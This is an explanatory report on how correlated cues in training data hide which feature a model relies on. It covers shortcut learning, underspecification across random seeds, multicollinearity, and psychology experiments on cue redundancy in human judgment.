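# How correlated training cues hide which feature a model has learned to rely on

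## What does it mean for training cues to be correlated?

An image classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from thousands of pictures, each with the correct label attached. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels. Several properties of a picture usually predict its label. Cows mostly stand on grass, so in a collection of farm photographs a green background predicts the label "cow" nearly as well as the animal does. Properties that tend to occur together like this are called correlated cues. A model that relies on the grass and a model that relies on the animal give the same answers for almost every photograph in the collection. Their answers differ only when one cue appears without the other, as in a photograph of a cow on a beach.

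*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple neural network trained to tell stars from moons. Each of the 4,000 training images showed one shape on a blank canvas, half of them a star and half a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network had three fully connected layers, meaning that every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. It classified the training images with 100% accuracy, but on 2,000 new images in which either shape could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance. It had learned to classify the images by the shape's position, and had apparently learned almost nothing about what the shapes look like.

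A *cue* is a property of the input that a learner can use to predict the right answer or, if the learner is an agent, to find reward. Shape is one cue in these images. Another is position, meaning which pair of opposite quarters the object lies in. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, stress that cues belong to the data and are independent of the model. For example, the moon is in the top left quarter whether or not any network uses that fact. Shape is the *intended cue*, which the designers want the model to use. Position is a *spurious cue*, which predicts the answer in training but need not do so elsewhere.

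Shape is the intended cue only because the designers wanted a shape detector. If they had wanted a position detector, the same network with the same weights would have been a complete success, and shape would have been the spurious cue. In statistics, "spurious" has a stricter meaning: it describes a correlation between two things neither of which causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few machine-learning papers apply that test. Researchers instead ask whether a cue is relevant to the task, whether it holds up on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether its use does harm. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. The correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense but stable enough to be useful for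 prediction. This report calls a correlation spurious if it can break, which is also the reason that Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give for the name in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*.

*Cue validity* is how strongly a single cue correlates with the right answer, and *cue redundancy* is how strongly the cues correlate with one another. When the cues and the answer each have two equally common values, both measures can be calculated by counting examples. A cue that indicates the right answer in a share *p* of the examples has a validity of 2*p* − 1, so a cue that is always right has validity 1 and a cue that is right half the time has validity 0. Redundancy is the share of examples in which the cues agree minus the share in which they disagree. In the star-and-moon training set, every cue has validity 1 and the redundancy is also 1.

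The validities of two cues limit how low their redundancy can be, because the cues can disagree only where one of them is wrong. If each is right in 95% of the examples (a validity of 0.9), they disagree in at most 10%, so their redundancy is at least 0.8. Any two very good cues for the same answer are therefore correlated in the data, even if nothing else connects them.

A *matched case* is an example in which the intended and the spurious cue point to the same answer, and a *conflict case* is one in which they point to different answers. Two cues with two values each make four combinations:

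| Shape | Position | Kind of case | Share of training images | Share with random positions | A shape rule answers | A position rule answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| star | star quarters | matched | 50% | about 25% | star | star |
| star | moon quarters | conflict | none | about 25% | star | moon |
| moon | star quarters | conflict | none | about 25% | moon | star |
| moon | moon quarters | matched | 50% | about 25% | moon | moon |

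The last two columns differ only in the conflict rows, which are empty in training. These rows also explain the 51.0%. A network that followed position exactly would get every matched case right and every conflict case wrong, for an average of 50%. A network that guessed at random would also average 50%. Accuracy on the conflict cases alone distinguishes them, because it would be near zero for the network that followed position and near 50% for the one that guessed.

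*Decoupling* is any change in the data or the situation that makes previously correlated cues disagree, such as the random placement here. A change can decouple one pair of cues while leaving another pair correlated. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which runs the same small filters over the whole image. Theirs then averaged the results across the image, which discards most of the information about location. This network scored 100% on both sets of images, so it was not relying on position. It may have learned shape, but counting white pixels would also sort the images perfectly, because the moons were smaller than the stars and moving an object does not change its pixel count. The same paper lists pixel counting among the rules that fit and points out that random sizes would make that rule fail.

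The table extends to more cues and more values. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) lays the combinations out as a grid. With *L* shapes and *L* colours, the grid has *L*² cells, and if each shape always comes with its own colour, training fills only the *L* cells on the diagonal. A model that follows colour perfectly but is graded on shape, with all cells weighted equally, is right only on the diagonal. It therefore scores 1/*L*, which is one half with two values and one third with three. A single off-diagonal image can also be informative. If small objects, triangles and blue objects stood for three different answers in training, the model's answer to a small blue triangle suggests whether it relied on size, shape or colour.

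In natural data, the conflict cells are rarely empty. In Waterbirds, a standard test set of bird images, landbirds appear mostly in front of land and waterbirds mostly in front of water, with some exceptions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies the harder version, in which the training labels provide no way to separate the bird from the background. In text, a cue may be just the presence of a word or phrase. The informative conflict cell then holds texts that contain the phrase but whose correct label differs from the one it usually accompanies. *UNMASK* (2026) searches real training data for these texts, because a classifier that relies on the phrase will still give them the usual label.

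When the intended cue is noisy, a learner can also score better in training by using the spurious cue alongside it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the answer that the core feature (which corresponds to the intended cue) lacks, and does so in training but not in deployment. This definition fits cases with a noisy intended cue, but it excludes position in the star-and-moon images, because shape already settles the answer and position adds nothing. The network in the toy example still followed position over shape, although it gained no accuracy by doing so.

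### Why held-out data usually carry the same correlation

A model might memorise the examples it learns from, so designers judge it on different ones. They usually collect one large pool of examples, shuffle it and set part of it aside as *held-out data*. The model learns from the rest, which is the *training data*. Designers often split the held-out data into a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final score. *Deployment data* are the inputs the model receives once people put it to use.

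Shuffling the pool before holding out part of it protects against memorisation but not against correlated cues. If the pool contains no star in a moon quarter, the held-out part won't either. If 1% of the pool are conflict cases, a held-out set of 1,000 images will contain about ten of them, and a rule that uses only position will score about 99%. Several rules can therefore fit the training and held-out data equally well, which researchers call underspecification. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) deliberately reproduced this feature of ordinary practice by setting how often shape and colour matched in artificial training images and giving the validation images the same degree of matching.

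Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals with good accuracy but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that technicians place on the patient at the corner of the image, and this helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. Held-out scans from the same hospitals show the same tokens, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

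A held-out set in which the cues disagree can reveal which one a model relies on, but to build it, the designers have to suspect the right cue. For many problems, they also have to find or create examples of such disagreement, which rarely occur. Mucsányi and colleagues describe another problem at length. Once designers choose settings by a model's score on data resembling deployment, those data have become part of development, and the score no longer measures how the model handles conditions its designers have not seen.

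### Present, predictive, relied on

The claims that a cue is present, that it predicts the label, and that the model uses it each need their own kind of evidence, though it is easy to assume that one implies the next.

A cue is present if it can be recovered from the input or from the model's internal activity. To test for a cue in the internal activity, researchers train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to recover it. A probe's success is only weak evidence that the model uses the cue. Hermann and Lampinen could recover an object's colour perfectly from an image network with random weights, which had not learned any task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, because it never varied. A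 probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on mixed tenses.

How well a cue predicts the label depends on the dataset, not on the model. In the star-and-moon training set, position predicts the label perfectly, but it doesn't predict the label at all once the placement is random. Validity measures this, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses "predictivity" for much the same thing.

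A model's *reliance* on a cue is how much its output changes when that cue changes and the others stay fixed. If moving a star from the top right quarter to the top left, with nothing else altered, changes the answer to "moon", the network relies on position. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same kind of check for information inside a network, where researchers remove or change the information and see whether the later computation changes as expected.

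Psychologists make a similar distinction for human judges. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains Egon Brunswik's lens model through the example of guessing another person's age. "Ecological validity" is the correlation between a cue and the true age, and "cue utilization" is the correlation between the cue and the guess. The two can differ. Brunswik's model concerns people, so applying it to neural networks is only an analogy. Cue utilization is also a poor measure of reliance when cues are redundant. On the training images, the network's answers correlate perfectly with shape, although the network did not use shape. This is why the definition of reliance involves changing one cue on its own.

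Tanaka and colleagues found a setting in which such a change is unusually clean. Their models predict which of two search algorithms will do better on an optimisation problem, from measurements of that problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, not the gaps between their scores. The researchers could therefore stretch and squeeze the scores while keeping their order, without changing the correct prediction. For a model using all the measurements, R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for) dropped from 0.85 on the original test problems to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to measurements that the stretching does not affect scored 0.45 on both, so a test on the original problems alone would have strongly favoured the model that relied on irrelevant information.

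Some reliance on a spurious cue can be optimal for a given dataset. If two cues are each right most of the time and their errors partly differ, a classifier that weighs both can be more accurate than one that uses either alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare a model's reliance with that of a statistically optimal classifier for the same data, and count only the excess as bias.

A *shortcut* is a learned rule that uses a spurious cue and fails when the cues are decoupled. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues, in new situations, an aim that differs from the intended goal but earned the same reward in training. For example, a game-playing agent that should collect a coin may have learned to run to the place where the coin always lay. In the stars and moons experiment, one extra batch of images was enough to expose the position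 rule, because the experimenters had built the correlation and knew which cues to separate. Designers who train on data collected from the world often lack that knowledge, and the cues may first conflict in deployment. What can designers know about the learned cue before then?

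## Why does a high score not show which cue was learned?

Suppose a learner has to predict a number that always equals the intended cue, *c*. In training, a spurious cue, *s*, has a correlation of *r* with *c*. Both cues have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The learner predicts *ac* + *bs*, where training sets the weights *a* and *b*. The weight *b* is the learner's reliance on the spurious cue, because the prediction changes by *b* when *s* rises by one and *c* stays the same.

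A rule that uses only the spurious cue misses the right answer by *c* − *s*. The squared error is *c*² − 2*cs* + *s*². Since *c*² and *s*² each average 1 and *cs* averages *r*, the mean squared error is 2(1 − *r*), which is 0.02 at *r* = 0.99. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1, so the wrong rule looks excellent. If the cues later become uncorrelated, its error rises to 2, which is worse than always answering 0. If they become exactly opposed, the error rises to 4.

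Most learners will mix the cues. If the two weights sum to one, the rule misses by *b*(*c* − *s*), and its mean squared error is 2*b*²(1 − *r*):

| Weight on the spurious cue | Error in training (*r* = 0.99) | Error if the cues are uncorrelated | Error if the cues are opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 4 |

At *r* = 1 the two cues are the same number in every training example. The error is then zero for every pair of weights that sums to one, including 2 and −1, a rule that responds to the spurious cue in the wrong direction. (Agents raise the same difficulty, since two different goals can earn identical reward throughout training.)

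The starting weights determine which pair of weights the learner ends up with. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. When the cues are identical, each adjustment changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A learner that starts with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = −0.1 finishes with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3, while one that starts with *a* = −0.1 and *b* = 0.3 finishes with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7. Both fit perfectly, and only their starting weights make them rely on the spurious cue to different degrees.

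### When more data helps

If *r* is even slightly below 1, only the intended rule has zero error, and two suitable examples would be enough to find it if the answers were noise-free. Real answers contain noise, which can obscure the right rule's small advantage. Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity. UC San Diego's *More on Multicollinearity (MC)* gives the variance of an estimated weight as σ²/(*S*(1 − *R*²)), where σ² is the variance of the noise and *S* is the cue's total squared spread around its average, which grows with the number of examples. *R*² is the share of the cue's variation that the other cues account for, which equals *r*² when there are two cues.

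Correlation between the cues therefore multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − *r*²), which Penn State's *Detecting Multicollinearity Using Variance Inflation Factors* calls the variance inflation factor. This factor is about 50 at *r* = 0.99 and about 500 at *r* = 0.999. At *r* = 0.99, only 2% of the spurious cue's variation is separate from the intended cue, and only that 2% helps determine how to divide the weight between them. The learner needs about 50 times as many examples to estimate each weight as precisely as it would with uncorrelated cues.

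If the noise has a variance of 1, the same as each cue, then with 1,000 examples and *r* = 0.99 the standard error of each weight is about 0.22, but the standard error of their sum is only about 0.03. The data therefore determine the two cues' combined weight quite precisely but give very little information about how to split it. A million examples would reduce the standard error of each weight to 0.007. At *r* = 1 the formula divides by zero, and the separate weights can't be estimated from any number of examples.

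Slides for a University of Chicago statistics course show this in real data. Three predictors of student achievement, covering family, peers and school, together predict it better than chance would explain (p = 0.0015), but none is significant individually. The estimated weight for school is negative, but its standard error is almost as large as the estimate, so it is not good evidence that better schools lower achievement.

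All of this applies to a linear rule fitted by least squares. A neural network often has more weights than training examples, which gives it many more ways to fit the same answers.

### Counting conflict cases

Many cues are either present or absent, and a test can then show which one a model learned only if it includes cases where the cues disagree. Suppose they disagree in 1 case in 1,000. A held-out test of 1,000 independently drawn items has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of containing no such case. With 3,000 items, the probability falls to 5%. When a test contains no such case, a rule that uses only the spurious cue gives exactly the same answers as the intended rule.

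A few known conflict cases don't solve the problem. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each minority group (the conflict cases) had only two samples. The researchers chose model settings by validation accuracy averaged over the groups. This measure greatly overestimated test performance and sometimes selected the wrong settings for the more complex spurious cues. A model that guesses on two such samples gets both right one time in four, so a search over many settings will easily find one that was just lucky.

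### Training the same model again

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the problem in machine learning. They call a training procedure underspecified when "it can return many predictors with equivalently strong held-out performance". The procedure selects only on the score, so which of these predictors it returns is arbitrary.

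D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic as one of their introductory examples. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and *D* separately. A β of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.45 with four infectious days. In the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 12%. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits to the same early data with predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

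Genetic risk scores are another example. They add up the effects of many genetic variants, some of which are so strongly correlated that researchers keep only one from each cluster. The team built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representatives. All performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so a score's rank among British participants only weakly predicted its rank among non-British ones.

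Nobody can list the equally good models this way for neural networks. The researchers instead trained the same network many times, changing only arbitrary choices, usually the random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which determines things like the initial weights and the order of the examples. They checked that the resulting models scored about the same on held-out data, then gave them *stress tests*, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to reveal a particular kind of behaviour.

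Fifty image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict whether it would do better than the others on the pixelated ones. The wider spread on pixelated images shows that the networks differ, but it does not identify which cues are responsible.

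The language experiments come closer to measuring reliance directly. The team trained five copies of BERT, a language model, from scratch and then fine-tuned each one 20 times (trained it further on a specific task). One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test compared "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" with a sentence such as "a doctor is walking", and measured how much the rating changed. This is nearly a direct measurement of reliance on gender, since nothing else changes. Across professions, the change in rating correlated with the share of women in the job at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. Models that relied less on gender were not noticeably less accurate. On the ordinary test, all the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to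 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The hospital example has an even clearer spurious cue. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from patients' records. Staff order extra blood tests for patients they are watching closely, so the timing and selection of tests help predict the injury, but these habits can differ between hospitals. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, with five random seeds for each of three network types. When they shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models did worse and their results differed more from one another. For two models that differed only in their seed, the changed decisions mostly involved different patients or different times.

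The medical-imaging results are less uniform. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from training than on the standard test. For ten models that classify skin conditions, sampling noise could explain most of the extra variation between skin types, with one possible exception.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The lowest-scoring models apparently relied on shared words. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings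 of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that models that used syntax and those that used word overlap lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

### Noise or a real difference?

Some of the variation in scores between seeds is luck on a finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and compared the results on two halves of the test set. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02% on the other half, so they were lucky with the images in the first half and little better in general.

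Jordan then trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied once this noise was removed. The standard deviation was 0.034% on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257% on sketches of the same kinds of objects. This supports the underspecification claim that models can be almost equally good on data like their training data but differ elsewhere. The variation on sketches is still small in absolute terms, and much smaller than what McCoy and colleagues found.

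Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a much larger spread in speech recognition. They fine-tuned the same model with six seeds on 460 hours of clean speech. The word error rate differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed that scored best on the held-out recordings scored worst on Common Voice. All six runs began from identical weights, so the starting point cannot explain the spread. The order of the training examples is probably the main cause, because most of the variation remained when the researchers turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

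Expanding the training data to 960 hours and including more difficult speech reduced the variation between seeds. The seed had a larger effect than a 2.7-fold change in audio compression on 23 of 30 fairness measures before the expansion, and on only 6 afterward. Training for three passes over the original data instead of one did not reduce the variation.

Seeds also affect the explanations people receive for a model's decisions. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights. The networks performed about equally well, but standard methods for identifying the most important inputs often gave different or contradictory answers for the same person. Averaging several networks made the explanations more consistent, but consistency doesn't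 make the average right. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if some of the equally good models generalise badly, averaging them all may do worse on stress tests than carefully choosing one.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) simulated how variation between seeds affects comparisons of medical imaging models. With a standard deviation of 1% between seeds, a 1% lead for one method was likely to be a false alarm, however large the test set. This is probably too pessimistic for large test sets. The 1% standard deviation comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the variation may be the kind of noise Jordan describes, and Sanchez and colleagues expect it to shrink as test sets grow.

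*PolyPythias* (2025) finds highly consistent training dynamics, apart from a few outliers, across 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. But the study covers general performance, linguistic representations and phases of training, and models can match on all of these while relying on different cues when the cues conflict.

### Is this just distribution shift?

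Models often do worse on data unlike their training data, and researchers had studied this as *distribution shift* long before 2020. One could object that underspecification is only a new name for it.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish structural failures from other kinds. In one well-known structural failure, a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the marks carried extra information, and any model that made the best possible predictions on those data had to use them. But in the stress tests, identically trained models often failed in different ways, which structural failure alone doesn't explain.

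They argue that in many tasks the intended cue is enough to solve the task, but the training data lack the examples that would separate it from the alternatives. In causal statistics this is a lack of positivity, meaning that some combinations of conditions never occur, as in the empty conflict rows of the star-and-moon table.

In the two-cue formula, the error after a shift is 2*b*²(1 − *r*′), where *r*′ is the new correlation between the cues. The error therefore depends on both the shift, which determines *r*′, and underspecification, which leaves *b* undetermined. The objection is right that no failure appears until something shifts, but knowing the shift isn't enough to predict which model will fail. In a theoretical analysis of simple networks with random first layers, D'Amour and colleagues could choose a small shift that tripled one network's error and barely affected another with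 the same held-out error.

A model that stops using a spurious cue will score worse on held-out data if the cue carries extra information, but if the problem is underspecification, designers should be able to rule out the bad models without lowering the score. D'Amour and colleagues found preliminary support for this in the kidney model, which scored just as well on the ordinary test when they trained it without the time of day.

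In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict survival ten years after treatment. They trained an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees. Clinicians expect survival to fall as cancer stage rises, all else being equal, but the model's predictions went up and down erratically. The team surveyed five clinicians, identified nine features that should only lower predicted survival, and trained a second model that had to follow this rule. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning each would rank a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time.

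The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients, but with more patients the two models scored about the same. Their predictions for individual patients grew more similar as the data increased, but the difference levelled off well above zero. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' expectations made performance worse, so the score did exclude some rules.

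This is good evidence that the score did not determine which cues the model used, and that medical knowledge could guide that choice without reducing accuracy. It is weaker evidence about other settings. The team compared two training procedures rather than repeated runs of one, studied a single disease, and did not test the models on patients from another source. They also showed six clinicians explanations of both models' predictions for 216 patients. The clinicians were more likely to prefer the constrained model when the explanations differed more.

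*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence against worrying too much. Across several image datasets, held-out accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and tested on a newly collected version, *R*² was 0.997 after a standard rescaling of the accuracies. A fit that close leaves little room for models with the same held-out accuracy to differ on the new images. The pattern also held for satellite photographs.

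The pattern broke down for tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy at detecting tumours scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. Hospitals stain and scan slides differently. The pattern was also weaker for some artificial changes to images, such as added noise. This fits the results of D'Amour and colleagues, whose image classifiers varied a lot in accuracy on some artificial corruptions but had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

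A high score is sometimes a good guide to performance on other data, but the score alone isn't enough to tell when. Methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data don't yet solve this problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared such methods, found that they failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations between subgroups and labels. They worked reasonably well on subgroups without such correlations, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between predicted and actual performance.

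Disagreement between seeds shows that the training data didn't fully determine what the models learned, but models can also agree without having learned the intended cue. For example, if two-cue learners all start with both weights at zero and the cues are identical, each finishes with half its weight on the spurious cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent can rely on spurious cues even in easy tasks where the intended cue should be enough. A training procedure biased toward one cue may produce the same shortcut every time. D'Amour and colleagues therefore say that their method underestimates the problem. To find other solutions that fit the training data, researchers can deliberately train models to disagree.

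## What do people learn when cues are redundant?

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people since the 1950s, mostly through *multiple-cue probability learning*. In a typical experiment, a participant sees the values of a few cues, predicts a number from them, and then sees the right answer, repeating this for a hundred trials or more. The cues are fallible, so even the best rule makes errors. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on such tasks, with one cue or several. None of the experiments described here involves a neural network, and the psychologists did not make the comparisons with machine learning themselves.

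Unlike someone observing everyday judgment, the experimenter in these studies sets every correlation in the task. The experimenter can therefore calculate the best rule and compare it with the rule a person's answers follow.

### The lens model equation

Most of this research uses Brunswik's lens model of judgment from imperfect cues. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes an early application from 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' tested IQs was 0.47.

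That number alone doesn't explain why the psychologists did no better. They may have given the four scores the wrong weights, or applied good weights erratically, or the scores may have contained little information about IQ. The lens model equation separates these possibilities. It starts from two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the right answers and the other predicting the person's judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write it as

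*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

- *Achievement*, *r*ₐ, is the correlation between the judgments and the right answers.
- *Task predictability*, *R*ₑ, is the correlation between the right answers and the best weighted sum of the cues. It sets a limit on what any linear rule can achieve.
- *Consistency*, *R*ₛ, is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best fits them. It is 1 for a person who applies a linear rule without any error.
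- *Matching*, *G*, is the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- *C* is the correlation between the parts of the answers and of the judgments that the regressions leave unexplained.

In most laboratory tasks the unexplained part of the answer is random, so *C* is about zero and achievement is the product of matching, predictability and consistency. If predictability is 0.95, a person with matching of 0.6 and consistency of 0.9 has an achievement of 0.51, and so does a person with matching of 0.9 and consistency of 0.6. Two people can therefore reach the same achievement with quite different rules, just as two models can reach the same accuracy.

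### A confound in the early studies

In *The influence of cue redundancy upon the human inference process*, Naylor and Schenck (1968) trained nine groups of ten students for 200 trials each. According to the abstract that Holzworth reproduces, they combined three correlations between the two cues (0, 0.4 and 0.8) with three levels of task predictability (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). Achievement rose with redundancy, particularly in the more predictable tasks. Consistency also rose with redundancy.

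Knowles, Hammond and colleagues (1971) added negative redundancy, where one cue tends to be high when the other is low. Their 108 students learned fastest when the correlation between the cues was strongly positive and slowest when it was strongly negative. Positive redundancy seemed to help people learn.

Schmitt and Dudycha (1975), in *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*, objected that earlier experimenters had changed other things along with the redundancy. With two equally valid cues, *R*ₑ² = 2*v*²/(1 + *r*), where *R*ₑ is the predictability of the outcome from both cues, *v* is the validity of each cue and *r* is the correlation between them. If *v* is fixed, predictability falls as *r* rises, because the cues increasingly repeat each other. To keep *R*ₑ at 0.90 while *r* goes from 0 to 0.8, the experimenter has to raise each validity from 0.64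 to 0.85. Students in the redundant condition might then do better only because each cue was more valid.

Schmitt and Dudycha use Schenck's dissertation as their example but leave out the groups in which Schenck held the validities constant and let predictability fall. In those groups, consistency still rose with redundancy, though less strongly, so better cues can't be the whole explanation.

The design of Knowles and colleagues had a different flaw. They held *R*ₑ² at 0.84 and made the best weight on one cue twice the best weight on the other, so the validities varied with the correlation between the cues. These constraints imply validities of 0.83 and 0.90 at a cue correlation of 0.8, but −0.41 and 0.82 at a correlation of −0.8. In the second case, one cue on its own was negatively correlated with the outcome, although the best rule gave it a positive weight. This mismatch could easily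 have slowed learning.

An experimenter can avoid this problem when the two cues have different validities. For validities of 0.60 and 0.20, *R*ₑ² is lowest (0.36) when the cues correlate at 0.33, and it rises as the correlation moves in either direction. It reaches about 0.90 at correlations of 0.89 and −0.63. The experimenter can therefore switch between these two correlations without changing either validity and with little change in the predictability of the task.

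### Schmitt and Dudycha's experiments

Schmitt and Dudycha ran two experiments with 80 introductory psychology students, ten in each of eight conditions. On each of 150 trials, a student saw two cue numbers on a screen for about 15 seconds, estimated a third number, and then saw the correct one for about 10 seconds. The cues' validities were always 0.60 and 0.20, either both positive or both negative. The cues correlated at 0.89 or −0.63 in the first experiment, where *R*ₑ² was 0.90, and at 0.85 or −0.51 in the second, where it was 0.70.

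The students with negative validities learned little or nothing, although their task contained just as much information. With positive validities, achievement did not differ significantly between positive and negative redundancy in either experiment, but the students reached their scores in different ways. The positive-redundancy groups were significantly more consistent, and the negative-redundancy groups were significantly better at matching.

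The best weights show why matching was so hard in the positive-redundancy groups. With all variables in standard units, the best rule at a cue correlation of −0.63 multiplies the first cue by 1.20 and the second by 0.96. At 0.89 the weights are 2.03 and −1.61, so the best rule subtracts the second cue even though it has the same positive validity in both tasks.

This can happen when we estimate the weight of a lorry's cargo. The loaded lorry's total weight is a fair guide to the cargo's weight. Its empty weight is a poor guide, although bigger lorries tend to carry more. The two weights are highly correlated, and subtracting the empty weight from the total gives the cargo's weight.

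The matching score of any fixed rule follows from the correlations that Schmitt and Dudycha give. If the rule simply adds the cues, the sum correlates with the right answer at 0.80/√(2 + 2*r*), which is 0.41 when *r* is 0.89 and 0.93 when *r* is −0.63. Dividing by *R*ₑ gives the matching score. The table does the same for other rules:

| Rule | Weights on the two cues | Matching at *r* = 0.89 | Matching at *r* = −0.63 |
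|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the second cue | 1 and −1 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Use only the first cue | 1 and 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Weight each cue by its validity | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Weight the cues equally | 1 and 1 | 0.43 | 0.97 |

Weighting the cues equally is close to the best rule in one task and far from it in the other. When the cues correlate at 0.89, a person who weights them equally would do better to ignore the second cue. *Redundant* is therefore slightly misleading for correlated cues, because although the second cue largely repeats the first, the small part that differs raises the best possible achievement from 0.60 to about 0.95.

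Schmitt and Dudycha conclude that people respond more to each cue's own correlation with the answer (its validity) than to the best weights. The students' average weights were closer to the validities, but the students did not seem to distinguish between the more valid and the less valid cue, so roughly equal positive weights would describe the results as well as validity matching does. The weights are also uncertain, because the experimenters analysed the judgments in blocks of only 25, and at a cue correlation of 0.89 the standard error of each estimated weight is about 2.2 times what it would be with uncorrelated cues.

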